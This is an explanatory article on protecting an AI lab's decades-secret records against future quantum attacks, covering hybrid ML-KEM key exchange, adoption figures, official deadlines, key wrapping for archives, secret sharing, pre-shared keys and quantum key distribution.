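Some of a lab's records must stay secret for 25 years or more, but the lab still has to send them over networks and store them on disks. It can protect them in transit by changing the key exchange. To protect them in storage, it has to check every key between a file and the people allowed to open it.

### A hybrid key exchange, message by message

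Suppose the researcher uploads her transcript again, this time with a hybrid key exchange. The most common one on the web is X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve version of Diffie–Hellman, with ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three strengths.

The laptop's first message, the ClientHello, contains a key share for each method. The X25519 share is a 32-byte point on the curve. The ML-KEM share is a set of equations with small errors, like the earlier example with the secret numbers 3 and 5. The answers form three lists of 256 numbers. Each number is below 3,329 and fits into 12 bits, so the lists take 1,152 bytes. The laptop adds a 32-byte seed from which the server can generate the multipliers, bringing the ML-KEM share to 1,184 bytes.

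The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own 32-byte X25519 share. It also picks 32 random bytes and uses the laptop's equations to hide them. In the earlier example, the published equation had the multipliers 2 and 7 and the answer 8, although the exact answer was 7. To send the bit 1, the server adds 8, which is about half of 17, to the published answer and sends 2, 7 and 16. The laptop has the secret numbers, so it can calculate the exact answer. It subtracts 7 from 16 and gets 9, which is close to 8, so the bit is 1. To send the bit 0, the server would leave the published answer at 8, and the laptop would get 1, which is close to 0.

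An eavesdropper could break this toy version by comparing 16 with the published 8. The real server hides what it added by first combining many equations and mixing in errors of its own. It also rounds its numbers to save space, and the result takes 1,088 bytes.

| Message | X25519 share | ML-KEM-768 share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientHello, from the laptop | 32 bytes | 1,184 bytes | 1,216 bytes |
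| ServerHello, from the server | 32 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| Both | 64 bytes | 2,272 bytes | 2,336 bytes |

Both machines now have the same two 32-byte secrets, one from each method. Each machine joins the two secrets into 64 bytes and uses a hash-based function to turn the result into session keys. From then on, the machines encrypt everything they send, including the certificate and signature that the server uses to prove its identity.

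An eavesdropper with a quantum computer could work out the X25519 secret from the recording, but that is only half of the 64 bytes used to derive the session keys. The other half, from ML-KEM, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the session keys look random to anyone who lacks it. If someone breaks ML-KEM instead, the eavesdropper still lacks the X25519 half, so he can read the recording only if both methods fail.

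Some failures affect both at once, such as a predictable random-number generator or a debugging log that preserves the session keys.

The extra protection adds little traffic or computing time. The additional 2,272 bytes increase the traffic of a 100-megabyte upload by about 0.002%. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* found that, in Java tests, the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, took 88 microseconds to hide a secret and 56 to recover it, about eight times faster than X25519. The paper describes ML-KEM as less suitable for links with very little capacity. The larger ClientHello also often needs two network packets instead of one, and some old firewalls reject it. Using ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, adds only another 864 bytes per connection, so it is a sensible choice for records that must stay secret for decades.

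### Whether to keep the older half

Cryptographers agree that the post-quantum half of hybrid encryption is necessary but disagree about whether the older half is too. The NSA's rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM-1024 and do not require a second method. The agency is confident in ML-KEM's mathematics and thinks hybrids make software more complicated. Organisations that adopt hybrids will also have to migrate again when they drop the older half. The NSA accepts hybrids where a protocol or product needs them.

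The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, have recommended hybrids because researchers have had much less time to study post-quantum methods than older ones. Britain's NCSC treats hybrids as a temporary step towards using post-quantum methods alone. American guidance is also mixed. Vought lets civilian agencies use hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST has confirmed a way for hybrid products to pass the government's validation of cryptographic modules.

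The argument has been fiercest over TLS. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) describes a draft internet standard for using ML-KEM there on its own. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed X25519, has campaigned against the draft. He argues that keeping the older algorithm alongside ML-KEM adds almost no overhead and protects users if ML-KEM turns out to be weak. He also distrusts the NSA's preference for ML-KEM alone because the agency has promoted weakened cryptography before. Supporters of the draft reply that nobody would have to use it and that some customers need it to comply with the NSA's rules.

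The history of SIKE favours Bernstein, since the elliptic curve still protects connections that used SIKE in a hybrid. Against him, Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's new lattice attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Removing X25519 from the current hybrid would save 64 of 2,336 bytes. Complexity is a better objection than size, because programmers make mistakes, but browsers and large websites have used this hybrid for years.

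Using both X25519 and ML-KEM helps less the longer a record must stay secret, because a quantum computer will probably break X25519 eventually. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone breaks ML-KEM during the secrecy period, independent of whether X25519 is broken. For a record that must stay secret for five years, the curve fitted to the expert survey gives an 8–22% chance of a quantum break of X25519, so the chance that both methods fail is about 1–2%. For 25 years, the curve gives an 85–92% chance, so the chance that both fail is about 9%, close to the 10% for ML-KEM alone.

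For data that must stay secret the longest, a lab would gain more from combining ML-KEM with a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup, but its standard is still in development. FrodoKEM is another candidate, though it uses unstructured lattices, which makes it more similar to ML-KEM than HQC is. Its largest version needs about 43 kilobytes per key exchange, which is a lot for a web page but trivial for a large upload. The lab would have to arrange the combination with each recipient, because hardly anyone supports it.

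### Why key exchange comes before signatures

An attacker in 2038 may be able to decrypt traffic recorded in 2027 by attacking its key shares, but learning to forge the server's signature in 2038 would not let him impersonate the server in 2027. A lab worried about recorded traffic should therefore replace its key exchange before its signatures. NIST's Dustin Moody makes a similar suggestion for long-lived or highly sensitive data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

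Signatures are also harder to replace, because post-quantum ones are much larger. Regenscheid's (2026) slides for NIST list 384 bytes for an RSA signature and 2,420 for one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, whose public key takes another 1,312. A handshake usually involves several signatures and keys, because one authority vouches for another. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* puts their total size at about 15 kilobytes. Cloudflare plans to use a more compact kind of certificate in 2027. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (Dubey and Varshney, 2026) surveyed 32,011 websites and found no post-quantum certificates.

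The lab has to replace its signatures before anyone can forge them. An attacker who can forge the server's signature can pose as the server, agree on keys with the laptop and read the upload as it arrives. A hybrid key exchange would not stop him, because the laptop would be carrying it out with him. The lab should replace its key exchange sooner, years before forgery becomes possible.

### How much traffic has post-quantum protection

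Measures of adoption vary widely depending on what researchers count. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of human traffic on the company's network protected by post-quantum encryption passed half in late October 2025. The share was over 65% in April 2026 and 73% in December. Most of these users did not have to do anything, because browsers update themselves.

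Data is much less protected on the second half of its journey, between Cloudflare and the origin server, which is the website's own computer where its content is kept. Cloudflare fetches pages from that server over a separate connection, and Tom's Hardware reports that only 18% of origin servers support post-quantum methods.

Engineers log in to remote servers with SSH, which often carries passwords and source code. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, scanned 1.52 million SSH servers on 16 February 2026 and found that 45.2% offered some post-quantum key exchange. Only 5.8% offered ML-KEM-768 with X25519. Most of the other servers with post-quantum key exchange offered X25519 with NTRU Prime, an older lattice method that NIST has not standardised. NTRU Prime also protects recorded traffic against known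 quantum attacks, so 45.2% is the better figure for judging the risk to recordings. About 60% of the organisations in the study had no server that offered post-quantum key exchange, while 23% had enabled it on nearly all their servers.

The same team tested other services in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, using 10,000 addresses for each.

| What researchers counted | Date | Share using or supporting a post-quantum method |
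|---|---|---|
| Human traffic on Cloudflare's network | December 2026 | 73% |
| Popular websites opened in the Chrome browser | 2026 | 49.3% |
| SSH servers, any post-quantum method | February 2026 | 45.2% |
| Origin servers behind Cloudflare | December 2026 | 18% |
| Web servers contacted by address | 2026 | 9.1% |
| SSH servers, ML-KEM-768 with X25519 | February 2026 | 5.8% |
| Mail servers (IMAP) | 2026 | 0.6% |
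| Remote desktop servers | 2026 | 0.01% |

The 9.1% figure may be too low. In a separate test on Cloudflare's network, the team got a hybrid key exchange from 9,297 of 11,979 websites when it requested each by name, but from only 437 of 11,048 addresses when it gave no name. Many servers that host several websites probably cannot complete a handshake without a name. The figures for mail and remote desktops are so small that missing names can hardly explain them. About 43% of successful connections lacked TLS 1.3, which a server needs for post-quantum key exchange.

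Little is public about how AI services encrypt data. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude went down too, so at least some of their traffic passes through it. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* reports that the company has enabled hybrid key exchange for every website it serves, so it probably protects the connection between a chatbot user's browser and Cloudflare if the browser is current. That protection may not extend to the rest of the route or to the links between data centres. The two developers have promised to finish migrating in 2027, which implies that some of their systems still used older methods in December 2026.

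Scripts rather than browsers send most of a lab's own uploads, and they use whatever cryptographic software is installed on their machine. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries, did not support ML-KEM until version 3.5, released in April 2025, and many servers run older versions for years.

### Official deadlines

The American deadlines come from three 2026 documents. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June. Two days later, Vought issued memorandum M-26-15, with instructions for agencies on carrying out the order. Moody and colleagues published the final version of NIST's roadmap, IR 8547, on 27 October.

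| Deadline | Requirement | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2030 | Support TLS 1.3 or a successor | Federal agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange on the most important and sensitive systems | Federal agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | Certain government contractors, if a planned rule takes effect |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated: owners may use them at their own risk | Users of NIST's standards |
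| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the same priority systems | Federal agencies |
| 2035 | Migration of the remaining systems | Federal agencies |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed for protecting data | Users of NIST's standards |

The agency deadlines in the order and the memorandum do not cover national security systems, for which the NSA sets the rules. Officials have until 19 December 2026 to propose the rule for contractors. NIST's 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030, but Ivezic reports that the final version deprecates all key sizes. These dates may change, because NIST has since promised a faster timetable. NIST will also reassess how much longer the older methods can protect data, according to Biometric Update.

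None of this directly binds a private AI lab unless it works for the government, though customers may require NIST's standards in their contracts. The deadlines are also too late for long-lived records, because eavesdroppers can keep recording traffic that uses the old key exchange until then. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its target for full migration from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

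### The weak link in stored data

A lab can find the weakest point in a stored archive's security by starting with a file and checking what protects each key. Suppose a server encrypts every nightly backup with a new AES-256 data key, then encrypts that key with an RSA public key and stores the 256-byte result beside the backup. The matching private key is kept in a tamper-resistant hardware security module in another building.

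This is a sensible design against ordinary thieves, because the server holds only the public key, which can make backups but cannot read them. But a thief who copies the archive and the public key can wait for a quantum computer, factor the key with Shor's algorithm and work out the private key. As with static RSA, that single calculation might expose ten years of data, because the private key unwraps the data key of every backup made with that public key, without any attack on AES-256.

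Erasing an AES wrapping key would make the stolen copy unreadable, but destroying an RSA private key would not, because the thief could calculate it from the public key.

The lab can replace the RSA step with AES if the server may hold a secret key or can ask a key service to wrap keys for it. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that organisations do not need to replace approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security. If the server must be able to write backups without being able to read them, the lab can use ML-KEM in place of RSA.

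*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a system for small companies. It encrypts each file with AES-256 before the file leaves the company, protects the file's key with ML-KEM-1024, and keeps the private keys away from the cloud provider that stores the files. The key service runs on a server rented for €4.49 a month, where each post-quantum operation takes less than a millisecond.

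He also claims, wrongly, that an attacker would have to defeat both AES and ML-KEM, so the files would stay safe if someone found a flaw in the lattice method. Anyone who breaks ML-KEM gets the AES key and can decrypt the file, and breaking AES alone would also be enough. In a hybrid key exchange, an attacker needs two secrets to get the key. To protect stored files the same way, a lab has to derive the wrapping key from two independent secrets, such as one from ML-KEM and one from a separate symmetric key.

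### Re-wrapping and custody

Changing the wrapping is quick because the lab does not have to re-encrypt the files. It unwraps each data key with the old private key and wraps it again with the new method. For ten million files, at a thousand keys per second, this takes less than three hours, regardless of their size. The lab then has to delete the old wrapped keys, including those in all backups, or the archive will still contain keys protected only by the weaker method.

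Re-wrapping does not protect a stolen copy, and it leaves the data keys unchanged. If the thief eventually recovers a file's data key, he can use it to decrypt any copy of that file he steals later. If the lab suspects a theft, it should therefore re-encrypt its most sensitive files with new data keys, which protects anything it adds to those files afterwards.

If an archive must stay readable for 40 years, the lab will probably replace its security modules several times, and the engineers who set them up will leave. The lab should keep a list of which key opens which files, store the instructions and software with the archive, and test every year that a file still opens. Each time it changes hardware, it should also make sure nobody moves the master key encrypted with RSA or over an old TLS connection.

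Keeping more copies of a key makes it harder to lose but easier to steal. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being stolen and a separate 1% chance of being lost. After 30 years, a single copy has a 26% chance of having been stolen and the same chance of having been lost. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them falls below 2%, but the chance that at least one has been stolen rises to about 60%.

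### Dividing a key among several holders

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both dangers. The owner splits a key into shares so that a chosen number of them is enough to recover the key, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The owner picks a random number, say 4, and uses the line 11 + 4x. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 15, 2 and 6, and each person gets one of them. The first and third people can recover the secret from their two values. From x = 1 to x = 3 the value changes by 6 − 15 = −9, which is 8 after adding 17. Half of that is 4, so the line rises by 4 at each step, and its value at x = 0 is 15 − 4 = 11, which is the secret.

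The first person knows only that the line passes through 15 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 16, and all 17 secrets are equally likely. As with a correctly used one-time pad, no computer or mathematical discovery can change that. To require three people instead of two, the owner uses a curve that three points determine. A real key needs a much larger number than 17, but each share of a 256-bit key is still only about 32 bytes.

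Over decades, a thief might collect enough shares one at a time. The holders can prevent this by refreshing the shares. They choose a random line through the origin, such as 7x, and add its values, 7, 14 and 4, to their shares. The new shares are 5, 16 and 10, which still give 11. But if a thief combines the old first share, 15, with the new third share, 10, he gets 9 instead of 11. The holders never have to reconstruct the secret to do this, because each of them can choose a random line and send every other holder the value to add to their share.

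| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key in 30 years | Chance that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 26% | 26% |
| Three complete copies | 60% | 2% |
| Any three of five shares, never refreshed | 11% | 11% |
| Any three of five shares, refreshed every year | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last row assumes that the holders also replace any lost share each year. All four rows use the same invented 1% rates and assume that thefts and losses are independent, which would be false if all five holders worked in one office or kept their shares in the same software. The holders also have to send the refresh values securely, because an eavesdropper who can read the values sent to the first holder could turn an old share stolen from that holder into a current one.

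Storing the key shares costs almost nothing, but the lab needs five trustworthy people or sites, a yearly procedure and somebody to replace holders who leave or die. Attackers could also target the machine that reassembles the key. The lab could split the file itself into shares, so that its secrecy would not depend on AES, but each share would be as long as the file. Five shares of a two-terabyte model would take ten terabytes, or about $120 a year at the cloud price mentioned earlier. Splitting the file this way makes sense only for a few files that people rarely open.

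### Pre-shared keys and quantum key distribution

Two offices can avoid public-key cryptography on the link between them if a courier carries a random 256-bit key from one to the other. An internet standard from 2020 lets IPsec mix such a pre-shared key into the normal key exchange. Someone who records the traffic must then both break the key exchange and obtain the pre-shared key to read it.

Sharing symmetric keys by courier needs no new mathematics, and the courier is the main cost. Each pair of sites should have its own key, so ten sites need 45 keys and a hundred need 4,950, and somebody has to deliver, guard and replace them all. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys but gives no reason. For a lab with two or three data centres, a pre-shared key is still a cheap second layer of protection on top of ML-KEM. The courier could also carry a one-time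 pad at least as long as everything the sites will send, but the sites must never reuse any of it. The Soviets reused some of theirs.

Quantum key distribution sends an encryption key as single photons (particles of light), usually through optical fibre. The sender encodes each bit in a photon's polarisation, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks a setting at random to measure each photon. Afterwards they tell each other which settings they used and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

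An eavesdropper cannot copy a photon, so she has to measure it and send a replacement. She picks the wrong setting half the time, and when she does, her replacement gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time. If she measures every photon, about a quarter of the bits the sender and receiver keep will be wrong. They compare a sample of these bits and throw the key away if they find too many errors. If they compare 100 bits, the chance that she caused no errors in the sample is about one in three trillion. A collector who records the public discussion and the later ciphertext has no key shares from which to calculate the key.

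The NSA nevertheless does not recommend the technology for national security systems unless five problems are solved. The technology does not prove who is at the other end, so the two sides still need a pre-shared key or signatures. It needs special equipment that engineers cannot install or repair with a software update. Long routes need relay stations, which add costs and give insiders more places to steal keys. The security of a real device depends on its engineering, and researchers have broken commercial devices. An attacker can also block the link just by disturbing it.

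Supporters reasonably answer the first objection by pointing out that a signature only has to be secure at the moment of the exchange. The relays are a more serious problem. Ordinary fibre lets about 1% of the photons through after 100 kilometres and one in a million after 300, so longer connections usually pass through stations that hold the key in readable form. A pair of devices can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, not including the fibre. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies concluded in 2024 that the technology suits only niche uses. A lab with two buildings in the same city could make it work, but a courier with a memory stick would provide much the same protection for far less money.

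### Failures that are easy to miss

If any of this protection fails, the transcript still arrives and the browser still shows a padlock, so the lab has to check for failures.

The most common problem is a silent fallback. A browser usually offers a plain X25519 key share alongside the hybrid one, and an old server uses the plain one because it doesn't support the other. The connection works, but recorded traffic has no post-quantum protection. Some auditing tools would not reveal the fallback. *Nothing Breaks (2026)* reports that two of them, sslyze and CryptoLyzer, never mentioned ML-KEM when they examined a server that was using it, because their underlying software was too old. A third, sslscan, identified it correctly. Before relying on a tool, the lab should test it on a server that it knows uses post-quantum key exchange.

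Logs are better evidence than scans because they record which encryption method each connection used. Cloudflare's customers can now see this in their logs, according to the company's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026). Once the logs show that everyone has migrated, the lab should switch off the older methods so that an outdated machine gets an error instead of a weaker connection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports similar advice from Cloudflare.

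Even somebody who checks carefully can miss the problem if the traffic passes through a proxy. Many companies use one to decrypt their staff's traffic, look for malware and encrypt it again. The laptop has one connection to the proxy, and the proxy has another to the outside world. The researcher may see a hybrid key exchange on her screen while the proxy sends her transcript across the internet using the old key exchange.

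| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An old VPN between two offices | Its settings list only Diffie–Hellman or elliptic-curve groups, with no ML-KEM | Update or replace it, and add a pre-shared key in the meantime; Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* mentions hybrid IPsec that works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment |
| A proxy that decrypts traffic | The laptop sees a certificate from its own company instead of the website's, and the two ends report different key exchanges | Upgrade the proxy's outside connection, or let sensitive uploads bypass it |
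| A silent fallback to older methods | The server's logs show plain X25519, or TLS 1.2 | Update the outdated side, then switch off the older methods |
| A forgotten backup key | An old backup opens on a test machine with a key that is missing from the lab's list | Find every copy, re-wrap what the lab still needs and erase the key; if it is an RSA key, assume that stolen copies will become readable |
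| A partner that has not migrated | The lab's logs show older methods only for that partner's addresses; files sent by encrypted email do not appear there, so the lab has to ask | Hold back long-lived records, or let the partner read them on the lab's own machines |
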